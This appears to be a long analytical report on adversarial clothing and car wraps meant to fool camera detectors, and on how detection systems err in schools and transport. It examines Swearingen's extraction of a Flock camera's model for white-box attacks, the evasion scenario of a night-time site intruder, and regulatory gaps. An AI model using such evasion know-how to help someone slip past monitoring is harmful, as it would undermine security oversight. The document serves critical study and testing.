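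## Demonstrations and attempts outside the laboratory

In the summer of 2026, an artist and a security specialist tried adversarial patterns in public, and both deceived real detection software. Neither has shown that a pattern got anyone past a camera that police were relying on at the time, although some headlines suggested this had happened.

### A shirt for Kottbusser Tor

Berlin's police recently put their first object-recognition cameras outside Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station. The area is one of seven that the police classify as prone to crime, according to The Left Berlin's *Berlin enters new surveillance era*. The police will not say which software the cameras run or who makes it.

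The artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt in response. Koebler tried it in front of Weckert's camera, which ran YOLO and sent its picture to a large screen. A green box labelled "person" disappeared when Koebler held the shirt in front of himself and returned when he moved it away.

The shirt therefore works on a real camera with a widely used detector, but the test was easy. Weckert had computed the pattern on YOLO, and Koebler held the shirt up instead of wearing it, which probably kept the pattern flatter and hid more of his body. He does not mention holding up a plain shirt for comparison.

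In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) warns that results depend on the model, distance, angle and light, and he makes no claim about any government system. He filmed the shirt at Kottbusser Tor, but the detection boxes in his demonstrations come from an open-source version of YOLO, not from the police cameras. He told Koebler that he would release a new pattern for every new version of YOLO.

He trained the pattern with software released by the researchers who made the all-over clothing design of 2022. When *AdvSerial* tested that design, YOLOv5 still detected its wearers 53% of the time as they walked. Weckert's version may do better, but someone crossing the square in it would probably still be detected now and then. The police software is also meant for a different task, recognising behaviour such as a punch. It may also follow the movement of limbs as well as draw boxes around people,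 and nobody outside the project can check how the shirt would affect that.

### A wrapped Toyota and a Flock camera

Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that photograph passing cars and read their number plates. Bill Swearingen, a security specialist from Kansas City, has spent about a year computing patterns for clothing and cars in a project called noRecognition. He extracted the model file from a Flock camera and ran roughly 31 million tests on a range of models, according to *The Camouflage Hoodie* by the blogger rawveg (2026). Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* describes these tests as digital.

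Press reports often mention that the patterns defeated 11 surveillance models. As hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026) explains, only five of these detect people, while four find faces and two match faces to identities. One of the five person detectors came from a commercial camera in use, so Swearingen could attack it as a white box. Clothing with a pattern over its whole area hid people from that detector in 148 of 240 digital trials (61.7%), compared with 90% for a public version of YOLOv5.

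Unlike many academic studies, Swearingen's method tests each pattern on people who were not used to compute it and compares it with a plain black garment of the same size. However, hamradio.my gives no result for the black garment in those 240 trials, so we can't tell how much of the 61.7% came from the pattern. The detector still found the person in 92 trials, even though Swearingen had the exact model and the cloth existed only in software.

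The first public test took place in August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. The security company Bitdefender reported that the camera's software logged nothing. TechSpot quotes Swearingen as saying afterwards, "We proved it was effective." Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) said in its headline that Flock's cameras could not recognize the Toyota as a car.

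Donut Media's video of its tests, released about three weeks later, made the pattern look less effective. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera still detected the car when the pattern covered only the bodywork, and that at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Carscoops concludes that the team "barely" beat the camera.

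This confirms that one car, with its windows covered, escaped detection by one real Flock camera. The team could also read the camera's confidence scores and keep adding film until the car no longer triggered it, which a driver on a public road cannot do. Carscoops does not say how many times the car passed the camera. It also does not say whether anyone tried plain film over the same surfaces, so hiding the windows may have mattered more than the pattern. The video did not show that a car with clear windows could escape the cameras along an ordinary road.

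Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* went further by arguing that patterns that beat 11 open-source models must also fool Axon's body cameras and devices running Clearview AI. This assumes that the patterns work on models nobody has tested them against. Clearview also matches faces instead of detecting people. Swearingen himself discussed this distinction in Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*.

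rawveg reports that 1,138 backers had nevertheless pledged $194,103 for the clothing on Kickstarter by 4 September, about $171 each. In Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls such clothing mostly security theatre and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. His view seems right for the shirts, since the only public test against a Flock camera used a car. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) had already described a call for trials in varied real places, with people of different heights, builds and mobility.

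The manufacturers have provided little further information. The Carscoops article includes no reply from Flock, which could say whether its other cameras run the model that Swearingen extracted. In Berlin, outsiders have no supplier to ask because of the secrecy.

### Crime and war

None of these accounts describes a crime in which an adversarial pattern hid somebody from a surveillance camera. In 2019, an American security official told Biometric Update (*Novel techniques that can trick object detection systems sounds familiar alarm*) that a terrorist group or rogue state was "very likely" to exploit some technology that defeats security systems, but did not point to a case.

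The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A successful hiding attack raises no alarm, and an operator who later noticed the missed detection on the recording might mistake it for an ordinary error. False-detection attacks leave more evidence because pictures accompany the alarms.

Confirmation is even harder in war. If a drone with machine-vision guidance hits a wooden tank, the decoy may have deceived the vision model or a pilot who chose the target before the drone took over. A convincing decoy would probably fool both. Showing that a pattern misled the model would require the drone's video and detection records, and ideally a test of the same model on a plain object. None of the accounts here includes such evidence for a drone in combat, so wartime use against machine vision is also unconfirmed.

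### The argument from cheaper means

The most detailed argument against worrying about these attacks comes from the RAND Corporation. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the American military than academic research implies. They imagine an enemy trying to hide a valuable vehicle from cameras, radar and radio interception. The enemy would need to know a lot about the software, and would often have cheaper and more effective methods.

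Their evidence on cameras comes from the desert flights that Hartnett and colleagues also analysed. At a height of about 30 metres, the patches made detectors mark the Jeep as two objects instead of one, but this effect disappeared when the drone flew higher. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work against aircraft much further away.

Zhang and colleagues compared an adversarial attack with cruder methods only for sound. A program that identified speakers from recordings was right 82% of the time. Adversarial noise reduced this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate, which discards some of the recording, to 32%. The cruder methods were clearly more effective, although the adversarial noise had been designed to defeat transcription, not speaker identification. Zhang and colleagues made no similar comparison for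 cameras, such as a patch against a tarpaulin.

Some evidence suggests that people who want to avoid cameras choose simpler methods. Gizmodo's *Trend Alert* reports that sprays and covers for number plates, which are almost always illegal, remain the most common remedies suggested in privacy forums. TheBlaze's *German Protestors Have a New 'Game' That Involves...Destroying Secuity Cameras* (2013) reports that opponents of surveillance in Germany turned smashing cameras into a competition called Camover. An attacker who already has access to the network can also attack the software directly, which *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes as often more practical than computing a pattern to fool the vision model.

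Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a pattern hides a moving vehicle in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the detector still finds the vehicle in 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 frames a second, or once every 3.3 seconds. They consider this enough for good software to follow the vehicle, but state that the calculation assumes uncorrelated errors. Misses in real video tend to come in long stretches, as they did with patterned clothing, so the calculation may overstate how hard it is to hide a vehicle.

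### When being unnoticed matters

Whether a simpler method is good enough depends on what the attacker wants to avoid. Someone bringing a gun into a school can put it in a bag, where no visible-light detector can find it, so a pattern would add nothing. Someone who fears being identified from a recording can wear a mask and a hat, which also hinder human investigators. A patterned shirt would make identification easier, because it is easy to recognise in the footage.

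An intruder at a fenced site at night has to avoid being detected as a person at all, because the software raises an alarm for anyone in the closed zone and nobody is watching the ordinary video. A mask doesn't help, since the software still detects a masked person. Smashing the camera or covering its lens cuts off the picture, which may quickly bring a guard. A pattern that prevents detection leaves the picture intact and triggers no alarm, so the site may not learn of the intrusion until the next morning.

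The intruder would still run a large risk. If the pattern hid its wearer for the entire pass 40% of the time, roughly the rate in the clips that Zhou and colleagues filmed, one camera would raise an alarm in the other 60% of passes, assuming that a single detection is enough. Walking around the camera's field of view would be safer wherever the site has a gap in coverage. But a 40% chance may appeal to someone who expects only to be turned away if detected and can try again another night. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in four would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%.

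Going unnoticed also matters to someone followed by a police drone. The sound attack is harder to notice than breaking the drone, but in flight it worked only with equipment attached to the drone.

The argument that attackers have cheaper options is therefore strong when the goal is to conceal a weapon or avoid identification. It is weaker where software alone does the monitoring and a delay would help the attacker. RAND's study also leaves out decoys and other false detections, so its conclusion does not cover someone who wants to cause false alarms, although a toy gun would be a cheap way to do that.

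### What secrecy protects

The Berlin police may have a good reason to keep their software secret. Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing a model, using a small classifier and digital changes to every pixel. The classifier was right on 73% of ordinary pictures. The table shows its accuracy under attack:

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
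| Its design and training data | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Complete secrecy reduced the damage by ten percentage points, but the classifier was nearly useless either way. When the attacker lacked the training data, hiding the design as well made a difference of three points. Zhang and colleagues still advise the military to protect its models and data, but to weigh the cost of doing so.

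Secrecy probably helps more against printed patterns, because a pattern designed for one detector often works poorly on others, and an attacker who guesses the wrong family of detectors may fail completely. But a model is hard to keep secret when the cameras that run it are mounted on thousands of poles. Swearingen obtained the model by taking apart a camera's software, and once someone publishes such a file, every camera running the same version is open to white-box attacks.

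Secrecy hinders honest testers more reliably than attackers, who don't have to ask permission or publish their methods. Weckert cannot find out whether his shirt works at Kottbusser Tor, and neither can a researcher who wants to warn the police. Tests in real conditions matter because digital results can mislead. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) compared disguises worn in front of live face recognition with earlier research, and found that digital attacks work well but miss the complexity of real use.

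Swearingen also keeps his most effective patterns off his website so that camera operators can't train their models on them, Fast Company Middle East reports. This is a sensible precaution, since Wei and colleagues made a patch useless by retraining a detector on it. But nobody else can check how well those patterns work unless a buyer lends a shirt for testing.

The police could let an independent laboratory test the cameras at Kottbusser Tor under a confidentiality agreement and publish the miss rates but not the model. The tests could include several people walking across the square by day and night, wearing Weckert's shirt and a plain one of the same size. An attacker would learn from the results whether Weckert's shirt works, but not how to compute a better one.

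## Error records of detection systems in public service

Schools and transport operators have used detection software long enough to have a record of the mistakes it makes when nobody is trying to deceive it. In American schools, Omnilert's software has both raised a false alarm and missed a real gun. It reported a nonexistent gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and raised no alarm when a student brought a gun to Antioch High School in Nashville.

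### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's school district introduced Omnilert's gun-detection software in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). When the software flags a possible gun with a high enough score, Omnilert's monitoring staff review the image and decide whether to forward it. The district's safety staff then either validate the alert, which means notifying the police, or cancel it. Principals receive the same messages for information only.

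On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students were sitting outside Kenwood after football practice, waiting for a ride home. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety managers and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
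| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers corrected the mistake within two minutes, but the police still came 17 minutes later. The students' legal complaint, summarised by Simpson (2026) in *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, alleges that at least six police cars and eight officers arrived, several of the officers with guns drawn, and that they ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. After the officers found no weapon, one reportedly said, "It's the Omnilert."

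Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the incident and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text message saying the alert had been cancelled. The principal tried to reach the safety staff but noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

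The principal's call also moved the alert outside the system where the safety staff had cancelled it. The officers on their way to Kenwood were responding to a phone call about an armed person, and Omnilert's software could not recall them. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

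Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school district and ten from the police. The inspector general advised the district to reconsider that number. If each recipient had a 2% chance of overlooking a cancellation, the chance that at least one of the 15 would overlook it is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. With five recipients, it is about 10%. But if the list is too short, there may be nobody available to respond when the gun is real.

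The inspector general also recommended that staff read alerts in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that administrators and police train together twice a year. The district said principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but it could not produce attendance records. It accepted the recommendations and retrained all its administrators that November. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that very bad events tend to have "multiple failure points".

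### What the software reacted to

The inspector general concluded that both the bag and the position and movement of Allen's hand contributed to the alert. Allen was holding an object near his hip, at a slight angle, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface played a part. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

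More than one of these explanations can be true, because a detector scores everything inside a box, including the hand. To separate the causes, someone would have to run the same model on copies of the frame with, for instance, the bag painted out or the reflection removed.

Allen's grandfather suspects racial bias because all four students are Black. The inspector general found no bias and noted that the software does not consider race or gender. But a detector with no input for race can still make more mistakes on people with dark skin, for example if most of the guns in its training pictures are in pale hands. A single false alarm can't show whether this detector is biased. Testing for bias would require comparing false-alarm rates for different groups of students, relative to how often the cameras film each group. Neither The Baltimore Banner nor WMAR mentions such a comparison.

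The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, alleges in its press release *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) that Omnilert's staff and the school's principal missed or ignored clear evidence that there was no gun, and that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. According to the complaint, as quoted in Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (2026), the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". No court has ruled on these claims. Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it to people for review.

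According to the lawsuit, the alert gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If that number came from the software's confidence score, it was never a reliable probability. A principal who reads "90%" will probably still think that nine in ten such alerts show a real gun, but the district's own records suggest a very different figure.

### From 1,000 flags to less than one police call

The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software had flagged. Between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% of the alerts that went on to the school district required a call to the police. For every 1,000 flags, that gives:

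| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Objects flagged by the software | 1,000 |
| Flags filtered out by Omnilert's monitoring | 960 |
| Alerts forwarded to the district | 40 |
| Alerts that required a call to the police | Fewer than 0.4 |

In other words, there was less than one necessary police call for every 2,500 flags.

The lawsuit claims, citing the inspector general's investigation, that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the figures do not show this, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. If a student carries a realistic toy pistol into school, the software is arguably right to flag it and the staff are right not to call the police, but that alert would be counted among the 99%.

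Even if 99% of the alerts had been plain mistakes, it would not follow that the software is wrong 99% of the time. That would confuse the share of alerts that are false with the share of harmless objects that cause an alert. If *g* is the share of filmed objects that are guns, *s* the share of guns that the software flags, and *f* the share of harmless objects that it flags by mistake, then the share of flags that show a real gun is

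g × s / (g × s + (1 − g) × f)

Suppose that one filmed object in 10 million is a gun, and that the software flags 90% of guns and one harmless object in 100,000. Among 10 million objects, it will on average flag 0.9 guns and 100 harmless objects, so about 99% of its flags are false even though it is right about 99.999% of harmless objects. For half of its flags to be correct, its error rate on harmless objects would have to be about 110 times lower.

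Almost any gun detector in a school will have this problem. Serious emergencies are also rare among the alarms that people raise. SecurityInfoWatch reports figures from CENTEGIX, a company whose badges let school staff call for help. Of more than 346,000 alerts in the 2025–26 school year, 99% concerned everyday events, such as illness or a pupil who had walked off, rather than a threat to the whole school. Unlike false gun alerts, however, these alerts usually meant that somebody needed help.

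The Baltimore Banner reports that the district has received thousands of alerts since 2023. If it received 3,000 over the two years, the software must have flagged about 75,000 objects, or roughly 100 a day. With 9,500 cameras in the district, that is one flag per camera every three months. A technician testing a single camera for a week would probably see no false flags and might conclude that the software rarely makes mistakes, while the district's safety office would receive about four alerts a day.

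On the same assumption, fewer than 15 alerts a year needed the police. The district's three-year contract with Omnilert is for $2.6 million, so each of those alerts cost it more than $57,000. Whether that is too much depends on how many of them involved a real gun and how many of those guns staff would have found anyway, and the percentages don't show either number.

### A gun that no detector filmed

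On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, who was 16, and then himself. Omnilert says its software did not detect the gun because no camera running the software filmed it. SecurityInfoWatch reports that investigators also attributed the failure to the camera's position relative to the shooter rather than to a flaw in the model.

In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. The complaint alleges that the software was running but failed to identify the handgun before the first shot, and that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon limit what the software can do. Matthews notes that none of these allegations has been established in court.

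The official explanation clears the object detector but not the system that the school relied on. To produce an alarm in time, a camera has to film the gun, the detector has to flag it and a reviewer has to forward it. Suppose a camera films the gun in 40% of attacks before anybody fires, the detector flags 90% of those guns and reviewers forward 95% of the flags. The school then gets a warning in

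0.40 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 34%

of attacks. A perfect detector would raise this only to 38%, but doubling the share of attacks in which a camera films the gun would raise it to 68%. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a detection rate of 90% to a school that would get no warning of two attacks in three.

An outsider can't easily check the explanation. If the gun appears in even a few frames from a camera that was running the software, the detector missed it, perhaps because it was small or partly hidden. Otherwise, the detector had nothing to flag. The lawsuit may bring the relevant footage into court.

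### Six guns in Nashville

Reports of successes are much less detailed than reports of failures. SecurityInfoWatch reports that Nashville's schools installed "a similar system" throughout the district after the shooting, and that it had detected at least six guns by March 2026. The article does not name the product or the schools, and it cites no incident reports. Nashville also brought in walk-through scanners after the shooting, and if those found the guns, the count is not evidence of how well the cameras work.

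Even six confirmed camera detections would not give a detection rate, since nobody knows whether seven guns passed the cameras or 60. A police or school record of each case could at least show whether officers recovered a real gun and whether the alert came before a student or teacher reported it. A correct alert that comes after such a report gives the school little new information.

Charles County, also in Maryland, installed Omnilert's software in 2023 and says it has had no false positives, according to a news story reposted by the police union branch FOP Lodge 4. The literal claim is hard to believe, because a neighbouring system run by the same company forwards at least 99 alerts for every one that needs the police. SecurityInfoWatch more plausibly reports that the county has had no false positives "of that severity", so the district may be counting only false alarms that led to an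 armed response.

Charles County's director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, attributes the difference to who receives the alerts. There they go only to the security team because, he says, "Principals are not security experts." This arrangement would probably have prevented the incident at Kenwood, where the security team had made the right decision. It does not affect the software's accuracy, however, and Kenwood was a rare event even in Baltimore County, so Charles County's good record may be partly luck.

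Short trials of weapons detection software can measure false alarms, but they are very unlikely to include even one real gun for the software to find or miss. In February 2026, Montgomery County, Maryland, told families at three high schools about a brief trial of AI weapons detection. The next day, a 16-year-old shot a classmate at a fourth school, which was not in the trial. If a gun is visible on camera at each school once every ten years on average, a three-month trial at three schools has a 93% chance of filming none.

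### Closed zones, crowds and abandoned bags in France

The French trial around the 2024 Olympics covered events more ordinary than school shootings. The official evaluation committee found that performance was very uneven and varied with the operator, the type of event and the position of the cameras.

The software did best at detecting people who entered a closed zone. This task is comparatively easy because one detection in an area that should be empty is enough to trigger the alert. People also stray into closed parts of a large metro network far more often than they carry visible guns into a school, so a larger share of closed-zone alerts will be correct even if the detector is no better.

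Results for crowd density varied more, because the software had trouble counting people when there were too many of them. In a tight crowd, people hide one another from the camera. If the software counts bounding boxes, non-maximum suppression can make this worse by discarding one of two heavily overlapping boxes as a duplicate, even when they mark different people. The count is then most likely to be too low when the crowd is most dangerous.

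Abandoned objects caused many errors. To recognise an abandoned bag, the software has to detect the bag, then establish that it has stayed in one place for a set time and that its owner has left. This is difficult when passers-by keep blocking the view. The software sometimes flagged street furniture or cleaning equipment, because a bench or a bucket also stands still with nobody beside it.

The results from RATP and SNCF don't cover gun detection, because neither operator used the weapons category. They also can't be compared directly with the American figures. A false alert at RATP mostly took up some staff time, so staff could tolerate many more of them than a school where an alert may bring armed police.

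The evaluation supports the scheme's later extension to 2030 more strongly for monitoring closed zones than for detecting abandoned objects, although abandoned bags are among the things that station operators worried about terrorism would most want to find.

### What reviewers catch, and what never reaches them

Human review removed most of the errors in Baltimore County. Without Omnilert's monitoring, the district's staff would have faced 25 times as many alerts. At Kenwood, the district's own reviewers recognised the mistake almost at once.

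But the company's monitoring staff had looked at the same alert and forwarded it. The students' lawyers call this a failure, though it may also have been deliberate caution, since dismissing a real gun is a far worse mistake than forwarding an alert about a bag of crisps. However, the more cautious the company's staff are, the more the district depends on its own staff to catch false alarms.

Guy Bliesner, a school safety analyst for the state of Idaho, compares these systems in SecurityInfoWatch to fire alarms, which also give false alarms. He blames poor human checking more than the software. The comparison holds for how often false alarms occur but not for their consequences, because police, unlike firefighters, may arrive with guns drawn.

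The number of false alarms also affects how often the checking fails. Suppose that a false alert has only one chance in 10,000 of slipping past every reviewer and bringing armed police. Over 3,000 alerts, the chance that this happens at least once is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

With 300 alerts it would be 3%. Better software and better review therefore both reduce the danger, and an attacker who caused false alarms would increase it.

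*Omnilert*, a web page about the case by the students' lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before they send officers, and that officers be told when a call began with an AI alert. At Kenwood, a dispatcher who checked would have found that the alert had been cancelled 11 minutes earlier. But the check works only if the caller mentions the software. The first officer at Kenwood was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which sounds like something a witness had seen.

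The same page suggests that designated reviewers should have to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This would have stopped the principal, but it could delay the response if the reviewers had cancelled an alert about a real gun. A sensible rule would let anyone who has seen a weapon in person call the police immediately, and apply the restriction only to people who have seen only the software's picture.

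Reviewers can also dismiss real guns, and the inspector general's 96% does not measure how often that happens. If Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 72,000 flags in two years and an auditor found no guns in a random sample of 300, the share of discarded flags that showed real guns could still be 1%, or 720 guns. To be 95% sure that the discarded flags included fewer than ten guns, the auditor would have to check about a quarter of the flags and find no guns.

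A gun that the detector misses is even harder to find, because it leaves no flag to audit. More reviewers would not have helped at Antioch, where no alert reached them. Random samples of ordinary video would almost never include a miss, because a visible gun may appear only once in several years. A school usually learns of a miss when somebody finds the gun in another way or fires it, so the records of these systems contain thousands of false alarms and almost no known misses, whatever the true miss rate is.

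The practical way to measure misses is to have staff carry a replica weapon past the cameras outside school hours, in different light, at different distances and partly covered by a hand or sleeve. If the software flags all of 59 independent passes, the school can be 95% confident that the miss rate under those conditions is below 5%. Baltimore County Public Schools (2024) announced that its system had been "tested and verified", but that phrase does not specify how many passes were made or how many types of camera were tested.

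## What laws, standards and contracts require to be shown

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires some AI systems to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err and include adversarial patterns. The requirement applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, gun detectors and many other camera systems generally fall outside that class. A buyer who wants proof that one of those systems resists attack may therefore have to ask for it in the contract.

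### What Article 15 asks of a supplier

*Article 15* of the AI Act, published in full by the AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also resist outsiders who try to alter their output by exploiting weaknesses. Suppliers must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

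Someone in a patterned shirt fits this description, so if such shirts are a realistic risk, the supplier of a high-risk person detector can't meet the requirement with encryption and passwords alone.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no test. Even adversarial training leaves a detector partly vulnerable to patterned clothing, and the article does not specify how much vulnerability is acceptable. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the technical standards that should address them.

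Suppliers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 of the EU AI Act also requires them to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they have tested, and any known circumstances that could affect those levels. A buyer should therefore at least be able to see whether the supplier tested the system against any attacks.

Suppliers of some connected products can also meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act through the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law. But that law requires the manufacturer to demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 demands, so somebody still has to decide how much resistance to adversarial patterns is enough.

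### Border towers and gun detectors

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and whether a system is covered depends on the purpose its supplier intends. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system off the list, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The table gives examples from that draft and from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

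| Intended use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Identifying a burglary suspect by comparing faces from a security camera with a database | Yes |
| Towers or drones that detect people so that border guards can respond | Yes |
| Police body cameras that infer aggression from faces, posture and movement | Yes |
| Detecting weapons or suspicious parcels | Generally no |
| Detecting running, raised arms or a fighting stance | Generally no |
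| Reading number plates to find a vehicle | Generally no |
| Following a suspect across cameras by clothing colour and body outline | No, if it uses no biometric data |
| A drone that looks for armed people at a reported crime scene | Not for that reason alone |
| A drone that searches only for missing people | No |

The same detector can therefore be high-risk in one use and not in another. A drone that finds people at sea is high-risk if its alerts go to a border patrol, but not if they go only to a rescue service. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* explains that this is because border guards act on the people detected.

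This line depends more on the effect on the person being watched than on the harm from a missed detection. A gun detector that misses a gun could lead to deaths, but it doesn't identify or profile anyone. The Act's education category doesn't seem to cover it either, because that category concerns monitoring students during tests.

A gun detector that automatically sent police might still be high-risk, because Annex III includes software that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities. Splitting the detector and the dispatch software into two products might not avoid that classification, because the Commission would treat parts that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

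Cameras that protect a power station or waterworks are harder to classify. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and in road traffic and digital infrastructure. The Commission's draft limits this category to operators that a member state has identified as critical, and excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. Read literally, the draft would exclude a camera meant only to detect saboteurs. But the Commission wrote it before lawmakers changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026, so it may need to revise this part.

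Drones also come under aviation law. If a vision model is a safety component of the aircraft, the Commission must take the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes the relevant aviation rules. Article 15 of the Act doesn't apply directly to the model on that basis.

None of these classifications is final. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June 2026. The law firm Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects enforcement authorities to use the non-binding guidelines as a benchmark. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

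### Later dates and older systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and postponed them:

| Systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as border surveillance and face recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, that are high-risk under EU product law | 2 August 2028 |
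| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

The last row matters for border surveillance. A supplier that sells the first unit of a model in November 2027 can keep selling identical units after the rules begin, and a public authority could use them until August 2030 before they have to comply. A private operator's older system may never have to comply unless its design changes significantly. This could discourage suppliers from redesigning old detectors to resist patterns meant to fool them, because the change might bring the detectors under the full rules.

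Missing standards were one reason for the delay. Authorities presume that a supplier meets a requirement of the Act if it follows the corresponding harmonised standard, a technical standard with official status under the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Suppliers therefore still have no harmonised test for resistance to adversarial patterns.

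The EU AI Act doesn't require an outside body to check every high-risk system. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems such as face recognition can require an outside check. The supplier of a border tower that detects people without identifying them would assess its own product.

### Guidance and test footage

The 2025 report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the problem in more technical detail than the AI Act. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage at which they occur. Evasion means changing the input to a trained model so that the model makes a mistake, which covers both hiding attacks and false-detection attacks. The classification includes attacks that use physical objects.

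NIST identifies three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up comparatively well: adversarial training, mathematical verification, and randomised smoothing, which combines a model's answers on many noisy copies of an input. All three have drawbacks, such as lower accuracy on ordinary inputs or more computation. NIST warns that stronger attacks have defeated many published defences. Its report is voluntary guidance, so it gives buyers terms they can use to write requirements but does not set a threshold for passing.

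Performance tests for video analytics are older than adversarial patterns. The British Home Office's i-LIDS library, for example, contains recorded footage for testing whether software notices events such as an intrusion or an abandoned bag. Some of the intruders try to avoid detection by crawling or rolling towards a fence, but the footage can't include a pattern that someone later computes to fool the product being tested.

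### Claims and contracts

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, a maker of walk-through scanners, of exaggerating how well its products detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. According to the complaint, the scanners had flagged laptops and water bottles but missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection and let some school customers cancel their contracts.

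The case suggests that a company selling camera software also needs evidence for statements such as "detects 99% of guns". It is a limited precedent because a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and the complaint concerned ordinary performance rather than resistance to patterns computed to fool the model. The action also came after schools had bought the scanners. If a supplier says nothing about clothing printed with such patterns, a regulator has no claim to check, although the Antioch lawsuit may show whether a supplier can be liable for failing to explain other limits.

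A buyer can use a contract to require evidence before relying on the system. According to the Commission's draft, operators of critical infrastructure can require compliance with the AI Act in their procurement documents. A school district could set similar requirements for a gun detector that the Act doesn't cover. Such terms are useful when they are specific. For example, a contract could specify the camera positions, weapons, lighting and largest acceptable miss rate, and require a new test whenever the supplier changes the model.

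The contract should also let the buyer hire an independent tester and publish the results, since a supplier could otherwise use confidentiality to hide poor results. It should state who pays for an error at each stage, because a false alarm may involve the detector, the supplier's monitoring staff and the school's own procedures, as at Kenwood. For a police drone, the test should include closed-loop flights with automatic following switched on, because a demonstration flown by a pilot would not test that function.

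### Three hundred passes without a miss

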